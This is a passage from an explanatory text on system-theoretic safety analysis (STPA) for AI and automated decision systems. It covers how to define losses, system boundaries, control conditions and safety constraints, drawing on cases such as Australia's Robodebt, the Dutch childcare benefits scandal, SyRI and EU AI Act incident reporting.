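The missing word probably matters less than it seems, because "physical" is most naturally read as describing only the injury, with damage to health as a separate item. A psychiatric illness brought on by a false debt therefore fits even the 1990 text. The larger gap is losses that affect neither health nor physical objects. Taking money from someone is not damage to property in the ordinary sense, and a wrongful refusal, a false accusation or a leaked medical record is even further from the definition. Under any edition, Robodebt's suicides and psychiatric illnesses would count. The A$751 million the government collected is a doubtful case, and the roughly A$1 billion it demanded but never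 collected would count only where the demand made somebody ill.

### From values to losses

STPA has no fixed list of harms, since a loss is whatever stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest three steps for drawing up the losses for a particular system:

1. Identify the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators.
2. Ask them what they value and what their goals are. Answers might be human life, or providing electricity.
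3. Turn each value or goal into a loss, such as loss of life or loss of power generation.

Analysts should describe a loss, like a hazard, without naming a component or a cause, but a loss can involve things outside the designers' control. They should also record their assumptions, including any losses they have deliberately left out.

Nobody is known to have done this for Robodebt before it began. The steps might have produced something like the following.

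| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| People on benefits | Enough to live on each fortnight | Loss of income they are entitled to |
| People who receive a debt letter | Being treated as honest | Loss of reputation |
| Their families | Their life and health | Loss of life, or illness |
| Taxpayers | Benefits going only to those entitled to them | Loss of public money |
| Ministers | A balanced budget | Loss of expected savings |

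Only one row would clearly count as harm under Guide 51. The losses also conflict, because the quickest way to protect expected savings is to put the burden of proof on recipients, which endangers their income. STPA realistically allows conflicting losses on the same list, but someone then has to deal with the conflict.

Leveson and Thomas are not entirely clear about whose losses belong on the list. They say it can include any loss unacceptable to any stakeholder, but also that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. An airline's management, regulators and customers have much the same interest in avoiding a crash. But someone who left the benefit system four years ago and now gets a letter from a debt collector is not part of management and not really a customer.

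### Three kinds of loss in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and sorted the losses into three kinds. One system warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. Another sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates images for artists planning a video.

| Kind of loss | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Image generation |
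|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury of a baby | Death or injury of the patient | None |
| Performance-related | Time; the doctor's reputation | Efficiency; money | Efficiency; quality; reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life, meaning comfort and autonomy | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

Only two of the 14 losses are safety-critical, and the image generator has none. An analyst using the traditional notion of harm would have had no reason to examine that system.

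The boundaries between the categories are less convincing. Safety-critical losses are the traditional losses of life, property and the environment. Performance-related losses arise when a system does not meet expectations, but Rismani and colleagues also include all loss of money and reputation, whoever suffers it. A pensioner's false debt would therefore be in the same category as a slow computer, even if the software performed as planned. The "sociotechnical" category covers a broad range of the remaining losses. The categories are a useful reminder to look beyond injuries, but readers should not take them as an order of importance.

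Rismani and colleagues also define loss more broadly than the handbook does, to include any case where someone disregards or violates a stakeholder's value. Under this definition, a hospital that shares a baby's records without permission has caused a loss even if nobody reads them. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) use STPA to check the ethics of a system that shortlists job applicants, and they similarly include "loss of fairness" among the things stakeholders may find unacceptable. "Loss of fairness" has the same weakness as the hazard "the model is biased", because an analyst cannot tell whether that loss has happened until somebody decides what fairness requires of a shortlist.

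### Serious incidents in European law

Lawmakers have widened the notion of harm as well. The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, obliges companies to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
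- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Guide 51 already covers death, ill health and damage to property or the environment. A breach of fundamental rights is different because it requires no injury. A program that rejects job applicants because of their ethnic origin could cause a serious incident while working as its designers intended. The other three outcomes must involve a death or meet a test of seriousness, but a breach of rights has no such threshold, so one unlawful rejection is enough if the definition is read literally. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also includes harm to legal rights, but it is part of a reporting framework for governments and does not bind companies.

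Article 73 of the EU AI Act places the reporting duty on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the system's user learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's interests. An authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

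Under the AI Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to AI in medical devices. Lawmakers evidently thought that existing rules would cover deaths and injuries in those fields, but that nobody was reporting breaches of rights.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, keeping Article 73's date but postponing the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Read literally, the Act requires providers to report on a category of systems before the rules defining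 that category apply, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already use into line with the Act.

Official guidance might clear up some of this. The European Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2025 but only opened a consultation on a draft that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version was still unpublished in late July 2026.

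Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act even in Europe. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and Robodebt followed a fixed rule that people had written. The European definition of harm is therefore wide, but it applies only to harm from certain kinds of software, even though a false debt does the same harm to the person who receives it however it was calculated.

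### Why losses from decisions are hard to pin down

A plane crash happens at a known time to known people, and everyone agrees it is bad. Losses caused by decisions often lack at least one of these features. The examples below use invented figures.

If a rounding rule underpays 400,000 people by A$3 a fortnight, each of them loses A$78 a year, which few would spend an afternoon appealing, but together they lose A$31.2 million. Asking stakeholders one by one whether their loss is unacceptable is misleading, because many could honestly say they can live with it. An analyst also has to ask whether the total is unacceptable, and since no individual bears the total, someone such as an ombudsman has to answer on the group's behalf.

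Losses can appear long after the designers have stopped looking for them, and the evidence disappears in the meantime, as it did for people whom Robodebt asked about pay from five years earlier. Waiting can also be a loss in itself, even for someone who eventually gets a full refund. Safety engineers already recognize delayed harm, and the 2014 ISO/IEC guide notes that safety can include long-term effects on health. But while doctors can sometimes trace an illness to a chemical decades later, someone wrongly refused a training place at 20 will find it much harder to show what they would have earned at 40.

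A decision can also do harm when the information behind it is correct. An employer's model might accurately predict that applicants with a chronic illness will miss more days of work. If the employer rejects them for that reason, a more accurate model does more harm because it identifies them more reliably. An analyst who looked only for wrong predictions would miss this harm. Accuracy about a group can hide what happens to its members. If 10 per cent of borrowers in a district default, a model that gives everyone there a 10 per cent risk is right on average. A lender that refuses the whole district on that basis turns away nine people who would have repaid for every one who would not.

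The loss has to be defined more narrowly than rejection, however, for example as rejection because of an illness that does not affect the work. If 100 people apply for ten jobs, 90 will be rejected no matter how well the employer chooses, so listing "an applicant is rejected" as a loss is as useless as listing "aircraft in flight" as a hazard.

The problem is worse when someone gains from the error. Every dollar that Robodebt collected on a false debt counted towards the A$1.7 billion that ministers expected to save. A crash costs an airline aircraft and customers, so the airline can see from its own accounts that something is wrong. Robodebt's accounts looked better with each false debt it collected, and any measure to protect recipients would have looked like a cost.

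Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups whose members are equally able to repay, and refuses 80 people in the first group and 120 in the second. At the first group's refusal rate, 40 of those 120 would have received loans, but nobody can tell which 40. Each of the 120 can know only that they have a one in three chance of being among them, and each file may contain a plausible reason for the refusal.

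The size of the lender affects whether unequal treatment can be detected. If the lender treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. A lender with 100 applicants in each group and the same refusal rates would refuse eight people in one group and 12 in the other, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The smaller lender may be treating people just as badly without being able to detect it. This is a problem for the EU's 15-day limit, which starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident and so may never start if a lender doesn't compare the groups.

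### Can such a wide notion guide design?

A definition of loss that includes death, lost privacy and a damaged reputation may be too broad to be useful to a designer. The narrower goal that nobody gets injured gives the designer a direction. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks the ways to reduce risk, starting with changing the design to remove the hazard, then adding guards, then informing users. That order works because the harm usually comes from something a designer can remove or put behind a barrier. A longer list of losses gives the designer conflicting instructions. The lender in the last example, for instance, can't find the gap without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and some applicants would consider disclosing this a loss of privacy.

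The handbook's sample list includes "loss of customer satisfaction" only four lines below loss of life. A company could also add its reputation to the list and then use the safety analysis to protect it, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to keep quiet about the harm it has done to others.

Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking mixed losses. Every later result in STPA links back to a hazard, and so to a loss, so the ranking carries over to the rest of the analysis. Of the eight sample hazards in the handbook, six link to loss of life or injury. The other two, a satellite that cannot collect data and a drone that does not complete its mission, link only to loss of mission. A team short of time can work on the six first while still recognizing that the other two matter.

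This ranking works less well for decision systems. Robodebt's false debts led to suicides, so the hazard "The agency asserts or collects a debt its evidence does not support" links to loss of life as well as loss of income. Losing a home, a job or medical treatment can also lead to loss of life. If nearly every hazard links to the top loss, the ranking no longer separates them, and the team needs some idea of how often and how directly each hazard leads to that loss. Ranking kinds of loss also doesn't settle how many small losses outweigh a large one. A hospital that ranks injury above privacy still has to decide whether to accept one additional minor injury to prevent 100,000 records from leaking.

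Still, the narrow notion has the bigger drawback, because it gives clear guidance about only two of the 14 losses in the three AI systems and none about the rest. Robodebt also shows that the losses are hard to separate. An analyst who had excluded money and reputation as too vague for safety work would also have excluded the steps by which the scheme led to deaths.

### Who chooses the losses?

The harder objection is that whoever picks the losses decides the result. Suppose the managers of DHS, the department that ran Robodebt, had done an STPA on their own and listed only "loss of public money" and "loss of expected savings". A sensible hazard would have been "The agency has not recovered an overpayment". To prevent it, DHS would have had to pursue every mismatch between its records and the tax office's, and make its letters hard to ignore. The managers could have followed every step of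 the method correctly and still ended up with Robodebt.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' views and values affect the outcome. They also point out that STPA has usually dealt with technologies where people agree on what is unsafe, whereas the harms of AI are contested. A fixed definition has the same problem. A working group and the national standards bodies chose the losses in Guide 51, and at least 75 per cent of the bodies that voted had to approve the text. The 2014 edition also ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, which are open to dispute.

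STPA at least puts the choice in writing. Rismani and colleagues describe current practice as a mixture of company policy and informal conversations among a few invited people. They accept that no method can force an analyst to list everything, but argue that a written list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. That is true only if someone with a reason to object sees the list. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, so a list of losses in the same file would have had few critical readers. Publishing the list would have been a much better safeguard.

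They also recommend involving the people a system affects and having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. For Robodebt, this could have been cheap and effective. Anyone who had worked casually while on benefits could have explained within minutes why a yearly average was wrong for them. But participation works best when people know they are affected. The 400,000 people losing A$3 a fortnight and the 40 unlucky loan applicants do not know, so someone with access to the statistics has to speak for them.

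Legal duties can define a minimum set of losses that no manager may take off the list. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, explains that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The same applies to organisations that use such systems to judge people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. This duty is in one of the Act's postponed sections, so it now starts in December 2027.

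Australia had a floor of this kind in the Social Security Act, but Robodebt ran for years anyway. A legal duty therefore needs someone outside the agency who can enforce it before the damage is done. Parliament can also lower the floor. If it had changed the Act to allow averaging, the person who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could lawfully have received the same demand for A$5,200. The demand would then have counted as a harm only if the list of harms included the recipient's own loss of income.

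## Where the system ends and who controls it

After listing losses, the analyst has to decide what the system is before listing hazards, because a hazard is a state of the system. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives. They recommend including whatever the designers have some control over within its boundary and treating everything else as the environment.

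Their example is a nuclear power plant. Whether an accident kills people nearby may depend on a release of radioactive material, the distance to the nearest city and the direction of the wind. Engineers cannot control the wind and may not be able to change the distance to the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard.

The city is a less clear case than the wind, because somebody does decide where people may live. If deaths outside the plant are the only loss, analysts with different employers would describe the same accident differently:

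| Analyst works for | Inside the boundary | In the environment | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's operator | Release | Homes, wind | The plant has released radioactive material |
| A planning authority | Homes | Release, wind | People live within reach of a release |
| A government in charge of both | Release, homes | Wind | The plant has released radioactive material while people live within reach |

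In the formula for hazards, widening the boundary moves a fact from the environment e to the system state s. A wider boundary does not always make the list of hazards longer. The government could clear the area and then stop counting a release as a hazard, but the operator has to assume the worst about the neighbours and prevent every release.

### Three boundaries around a fraud score

A hypothetical welfare agency pays 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are cheating. A learned model gives each claimant a score, and officers check everyone above a threshold. The model flags 80 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest claimants. Officers therefore check 800 + 4,950 = 5,750 people, 86 per cent of whom are honest.

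The danger to those 4,950 people depends on how the agency handles their payments during the check, as well as on the error rates. If the agency keeps paying them while an officer looks at the file, most will never notice. If it suspends each payment until the check is finished, and ten officers each get through 24 files a day, the last people in the queue will wait about five weeks without money. If the budget covers only two officers, they will wait about 24 weeks, even though the model is just as accurate.

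| Boundary | Hazards an analyst could list | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with its data and scores | Honest people in one group get high scores more often than honest people in another; a score rests on someone else's records | The developer; the agency's data scientists |
| The model, caseworkers and appeals | The agency has suspended a payment on a score alone; a claimant cannot get a wrong decision reversed before the rent is due | Managers, caseworkers, appeal bodies |
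| The whole agency, with its law and budget | The agency has suspended more payments than its staff can check; it is reclaiming a year's benefit over a small mistake, as the law requires | Parliament, ministers, courts |

A wider boundary brings in people with more power, but they usually take longer to act. A data scientist can change a threshold in an afternoon, while a new benefits law may take years. An analyst inside the agency might therefore treat the law and the budget as part of the environment. The analyst must then assume the worst about them, as the plant's operator does about the wind, and design a process that does not leave people penniless when the staff budget shrinks.

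### What it takes to control something

Placing something inside the system boundary makes it possible to control but does not guarantee control. In a control loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It uses the feedback to update its process model, a representation of the state of the process, and uses that model to choose the next action.

In Robodebt, DHS was a controller, and recipients' payments and debts were the process it controlled. In DHS's process model, a person earned the same amount every fortnight, and DHS kept using that model even after tribunals had rejected debts based on it.

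Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that applies Leveson's work to AI, lists four conditions for control:

- **Goal:** the controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
- **Action:** the controller can affect the state of the system.
- **Observability:** the controller can find out what that state is, through feedback, observation or measurement.
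- **Model:** the controller is, or contains, a model of the process. A person who relies on AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

Leveson and Thomas give an example of poor observability from a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Pilots kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not show the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the missing feedback to the software.

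A wrong process model can do more damage. In 2012 a Tupolev landed so softly in Moscow that the switches detecting weight on its wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy and applied high engine power to stop faster. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

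Dobbe uses the four conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch state helps parents pay for formal childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority, reported on it in 2020. A single office of the tax administration, Toeslagen, awards, pays and reclaims the benefit and enforces the rules.

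A parliamentary inquiry found that the office had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what remains after organisations withdraw AI systems, adds that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

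The number of recognised victims has since grown. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, who had received an average of about €40,400 each (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). In roughly 14,740 cases, a first check had not established that the parent was a victim, but a fuller review did, using more information and giving more room to the parent's own account.

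The total is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, the responsible minister called the report incorrect and incomplete. The minister argued that the records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. The ministry refuses to reassess parents it has already recognised, so the dispute may never be settled.

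Toeslagen also had a learned model, which scored applications and passed risky ones to an official for review before payment. It ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Officials also added its scores to several kinds of fraud investigation.

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that using applicants' nationality for one of the model's indicators was discriminatory. It later imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for this and other breaches, including keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in a different system. Frimpong says the model used dual nationality as a risk factor, but this seems to confuse the two breaches.

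In Dobbe's analysis, the action condition was met because the system informed decisions about families. The observation condition was poorly met because the inputs were illegitimate. The model condition failed because nothing in the system represented what a wrong accusation does to a family, and the goal condition failed because there were no safeguards. Dobbe argues that the office's model of the process should have included the effect of its errors on families' finances and health. The office could then have written constraints against unjustified accusations and given parents a proper way to contest accusations.

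This is more convincing about the office than about the algorithm, which Dobbe says clearly played a central role in the harm. The July letter lists five criteria for deciding whether the office was biased against a parent, one of the grounds for compensation:

- It stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- It asked for too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
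- It found that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could do all five without a model. The model influenced which parents they looked at, and it discriminated, but they could have treated a parent picked at random the same way. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the model could have deleted the nationality indicator and left all five practices in place.

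### SyRI, a different system

Dobbe describes the childcare scandal straight after another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), and applies the four conditions without clearly separating the two. Toeslagen used its own model on applications for the benefits it administered, whereas SyRI was a legal and technical framework that let the tax authority, municipalities, the police and other bodies combine their data to look for several kinds of fraud.

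In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) use official documents to reconstruct the steps of a SyRI project. The participating bodies chose risk indicators and sent their data to a foundation, which replaced names with codes and compared the data with the indicators. One official example of an indicator was a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year. The foundation then restored the identities of the people in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry for further analysis. The government kept the actual indicators and the algorithm secret, even from the judges who later reviewed the system. Dobbe's description of SyRI as "statistical learning" is therefore unconfirmed, and the court saw no sign that the system used deep learning or data mining.

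In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The law allowed agencies to use almost any type of personal data and was not transparent enough for anyone to check whether the intrusion was necessary. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The ruling did not cover the childcare model. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a more transparent fraud system might survive a similar challenge.

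### When advice becomes control

A SyRI risk report only flagged someone as worth investigating. The campaigners who sued argued that sending one amounted to a decision about that person. The court held that a report had no legal effect but significantly affected the person, and it took this into account when judging how serious the intrusion was.

Many scores are also advisory on paper, and their effect depends on what staff do with them. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in a control diagram shows only that a controller can send an instruction, and that analysts should not assume it will be obeyed. With scores, analysts also should not assume that staff will treat advice as optional, because they may follow it as an order.

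Some agencies may require staff to follow the score, but workload can have much the same effect. Suppose officers check 24 files a day and need five minutes to confirm a suspicion but 30 minutes to clear someone, because clearing requires evidence and a written justification. Confirming all 24 would take 120 minutes of an eight-hour day, leaving 360. Each clearance takes an extra 25 minutes, so an officer can clear at most 14 people. But 86 per cent of the flagged people are honest, so the officer should clear about 21. The agency can truthfully say that a human made every decision, but each officer still confirms suspicions against about seven honest people a day.

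After the fourteenth clearance, such an officer no longer has the power to act. The other conditions can also fail. The screen may show the score without the evidence, the officer may not know how often the score is wrong, or managers may count only closed files. An agency could test for this by comparing how often staff overrule the score with how often it is wrong. Here they overrule it at most 58 per cent of the time, although it is wrong 86 per cent of the time. To learn how often the score is wrong, the agency would need officers to check a random sample of flagged files without a daily target.

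When something goes wrong, the person nominally in charge often takes the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. People blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs responsibility as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

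In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Federal investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause, but as Dobbe points out, they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes with supervising automation.

Robodebt treated a mismatch with tax records as grounds for a debt, when previously it had only been advice to open a file. This went further than pressing officers to agree with a recommendation.

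### Is the model the right unit of safety?

Much work on AI safety concentrates on training models to refuse harmful requests, testing them on benchmarks and filtering their output. Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues argue that this focus on the model misses where harm arises.

Dobbe gives the example of predictive policing, in which police forces use learned models to forecast where crime will occur. Developers can test the forecasts for bias, but if officers patrol and arrest in a biased way, their arrests become the data for the next version of the model. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, and the police send 30 patrols to one and 20 to the other. If each patrol records two offences a month, the police record 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. A model trained on those records forecasts the same numbers, the police divide their patrols in the same proportion,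 and the next month's records match the forecast exactly. The model passes its accuracy test every month, even though it wrongly forecasts 50 per cent more crime in the first district than in the second.

A different model, such as one trained on surveys of victims, might help. But developers would only know to build it if they had looked at how the police produce their records. Dobbe recommends a boundary that includes both where the data come from and where police use the tool.

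Kroll and colleagues regard benchmark results for bias, safety or alignment as properties of a component. They consider these results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, because the same component can behave differently in another system. For example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

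Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same case against the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. The report defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which Dobbe says confuses safety with reliability. Aviation copes with mistaken weather models because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Accurate facial recognition, on the other hand, can help a malicious user persecute people more efficiently. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models.

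Neither work fully answers the strong case for the model-level approach. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. That ability is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the weights copies the ability. A hospital that uses the model can set excellent rules for its own staff, but they don't constrain a stranger with another copy. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, so the last reliable chance to control the ability comes before release, when there are no users to study. A developer also cannot analyse every hospital, court and school that might adopt a general-purpose model. Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report lists this breadth of use among the obstacles to reducing risk.

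The point about dangerous abilities is right, but system safety can account for it. The developer is in the same position as the nuclear plant's operator because it controls what it releases and has to assume the worst about who will use it. "The developer has released a model that gives anyone working instructions for a dangerous virus" is a state of the developer's system, leads to a loss in a bad enough environment and is never necessary. The system here includes the developer's decisions as well as the weights, so the developer has options besides retraining, such as keeping the weights private, vetting customers or cancelling the release.

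Other abilities are harder to classify. Defenders want a model that finds security holes in software so they can repair them, and attackers want it for the same ability. The ability is then part of normal operation, so the description of the hazard has to specify who has access to it, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

The argument that developers cannot foresee every use supports Dobbe's position more than the opposing one. A developer that does not know how a welfare agency will use its model cannot vouch for the result, even if the model scores well on benchmarks. Neither the developer nor the agency meets all four conditions alone. The developer can retrain the model but does not see the claimants or know the benefit rules, while the agency sees the claimants and can change its procedures but often cannot retrain the model or find out why it makes mistakes. Dobbe also points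 out that once developers know a model malfunctions in certain kinds of use, the resulting harm is foreseeable, and they should not rely on untrained users to catch the malfunctions.

System-level work can also draw the boundary too widely. Kroll and colleagues include "political-economic forces" in their definition of an AI system. This helps to explain accidents. But nobody who designs a fraud score controls those forces, so by Leveson and Thomas's rule they belong in the environment. If the boundary includes everything, it is hard to say who should act on a hazard.

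Dobbe's "oxymoron" argument is also too broad, because it applies to a valve as much as to a language model. No component is safe in isolation, yet engineers still test valves and plant designers rely on the results. Unlike a valve, which comes with a specification for the job it will do, a general-purpose model has none for deciding whether to suspend someone's benefit, so an agency that wants to use it for that decision has to write one.

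## How safety constraints are derived from hazards

An agency's specification for its decisions has to state what the agency must never do as well as what it wants to achieve. Safety engineers derive the prohibitions from a list of hazards, and the first step, inverting each hazard, is almost mechanical. For example, Leveson and Thomas invert the hazard "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" to get the constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation from each other and from other objects. Most of the work is in turning such constraints into rules for particular pilots, clerks and programs.

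### Goals, requirements, solutions and penalties

Leveson and Thomas define a system-level safety constraint as a condition or behaviour that the system must satisfy to prevent hazards and ultimately losses. Constraints are easy to confuse with other statements about the same system, as these examples for an agency that recovers overpaid benefits show.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Recover overpaid benefits |
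| Functional requirement | The software shall issue a debt notice when the evidence supports a debt |
| Safety constraint | The agency must not assert or collect a debt that its evidence does not support |
| Design solution | An officer reviews every debt before the notice goes out |
| Penalty in an objective function | The program that selects cases loses A$1,000 from its score for each unsupported debt |

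A goal is the reason a system exists, while a constraint limits how the system may pursue that goal. Leveson illustrates this with TCAS, an aircraft device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. One constraint on TCAS is that it must not interfere with air traffic control on the ground. The surest way to satisfy that constraint would be not to build TCAS, so the constraint cannot be the purpose of TCAS. Similarly, an agency could avoid asserting unsupported debts by never sending a letter, so avoiding them is a constraint and not the agency's goal. The distinction is less clear for air traffic control itself, where safety is part of the mission.

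A functional requirement describes what the system does. In the lecture notes *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) warns that what software must not do is not simply the inverse of what it must do. The requirement in the table covers only the cases where the evidence supports a debt, so a program that sent a notice to everyone in Australia would meet it. Leveson and Thomas write requirements with "shall" and constraints with "must" or "must not" to distinguish them, which helps when engineers have to trade one against the other.

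Leveson and Thomas leave design solutions out of constraints at this stage, because naming one early can make engineers overlook better ways to satisfy the constraint. Their constraint is that the system must detect a loss of separation and prevent a collision, with no mention of a device like TCAS. Naming a solution also makes it possible to comply with the constraint without preventing the hazard. If a constraint requires officers to review every debt, but they have only a few minutes for each, the agency will have complied and may still assert unsupported debts.

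A penalty puts a price on breaking a rule. Let B(x) be the money the agency recovers under a policy x, and v(x) the number of unsupported debts that the policy produces. A program with a penalty chooses the x that maximises

B(x) − λ·v(x)

where λ is the price of one unsupported debt. A program with a constraint maximises B(x) only among the policies for which v(x) = 0. If λ is A$1,000, an unsupported debt that brings in A$2,000 raises the score by A$1,000, so the program with the penalty issues it. If the agency sets λ above the largest possible debt, both programs choose the same policies. But then the constraint depends on a number, and a manager who lowers that number to meet a savings target has removed the constraint, perhaps without noticing.

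A constraint also has to be specific enough to check. One TCAS constraint lets the system reverse advice already on the pilot's display only in "extremely rare" cases. Leveson concedes that nobody could test this, and could not find a definition of "extremely rare" in the TCAS documents.

### Preventing a hazard and responding to one

Inverting a hazard produces a constraint that the system must stay out of a dangerous state. Engineers also write conditional constraints for when the system gets into that state anyway. For example, if aircraft come too close, the system must detect it and keep them from colliding. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the operators must detect the gas and act to limit the harm.

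*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper about systems with machine-learning components, combines the two forms in an example constraint that requires the system not to produce faulty information, or to warn the user if it does. Because of the "or", a developer could satisfy the constraint by putting a warning on every answer. Leveson and Thomas write the two forms as separate constraints, so an aircraft crew that detects a loss of separation in time has still violated the constraint against losing it.

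Inverting a hazard into a constraint can take some judgement. One hazard for an automatic train door is that passengers cannot open it in an emergency. The literal inverse is that they must always be able to open it, even at full speed. Leveson's constraint requires a way to open the doors for an evacuation when the train is stopped, wherever that is. It includes the condition that the train is stopped because a door that opens while the train is moving is another hazard.

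### From a reactor's temperature to the order of two valves

Constraints change as engineers make design decisions. Leveson's example is a chemical reactor in which a catalyst starts a reaction that produces heat.

1. The constraint on the whole system is physical: the temperature in the reactor must stay below a certain level.
2. The designers decide to control the temperature with a reflux condenser, which is cooled by water. This creates a new constraint: water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added.
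3. The designers decide that software will operate the valves. The software now has a constraint of its own: it must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

The programmer only has to deal with the order of two commands, not with temperature. This makes the job manageable, but the programmer may not notice if the order is not enough to prevent overheating. A program could open the water valve, open the catalyst valve and then close the water valve, which would satisfy the rule about order but let the reactor overheat. In the later book, Leveson instead requires the water valve to be open whenever the catalyst valve is open, which rules out closing the water valve too early.

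The better wording still depends on assumptions. Water may not be flowing when the valve is open, and even if it is, it may not provide enough cooling. The software may also be unable to detect whether the valve is open. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators ordered a valve to move and the display showed that it had moved, but the signal indicated only that the valve had received power.

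The designers could have used a mechanical interlock that prevented the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve was closed. The temperature constraint would have been the same, but the software would not have needed a rule about the valves. A British plant with a computer-controlled reactor of this kind had an accident in which every component, including the software, worked as specified.

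### The four steps of STPA

STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, organises this work into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses, draw the system boundary, and write down the hazards and the system-level constraints.
2. **Model the control structure.** They map which people, organisations and programs control what, which actions each can take and what feedback each receives.
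3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, they look for contexts in which taking it, or not taking it, leads to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might act unsafely, and how a safe action might fail to take effect.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the last two steps. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the unsafe control action as the computer disabling the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air. In the loss scenario, the computer does this because the legs vibrate as they unfold, it receives a touchdown signal, and its process model wrongly shows the spacecraft on the ground.

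The context "while the spacecraft is in the air" is essential. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, stresses that no control action is unsafe in itself. On the ground, the computer should disable the thrusters. Leveson and Thomas also insist that the context describe the true state of the system. Writing "The computer disables the thrusters when it wrongly believes it has landed" would be a mistake, because it includes one possible cause and so discourages the analyst from looking for others.

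### Losses, hazards and constraints for a debt scheme

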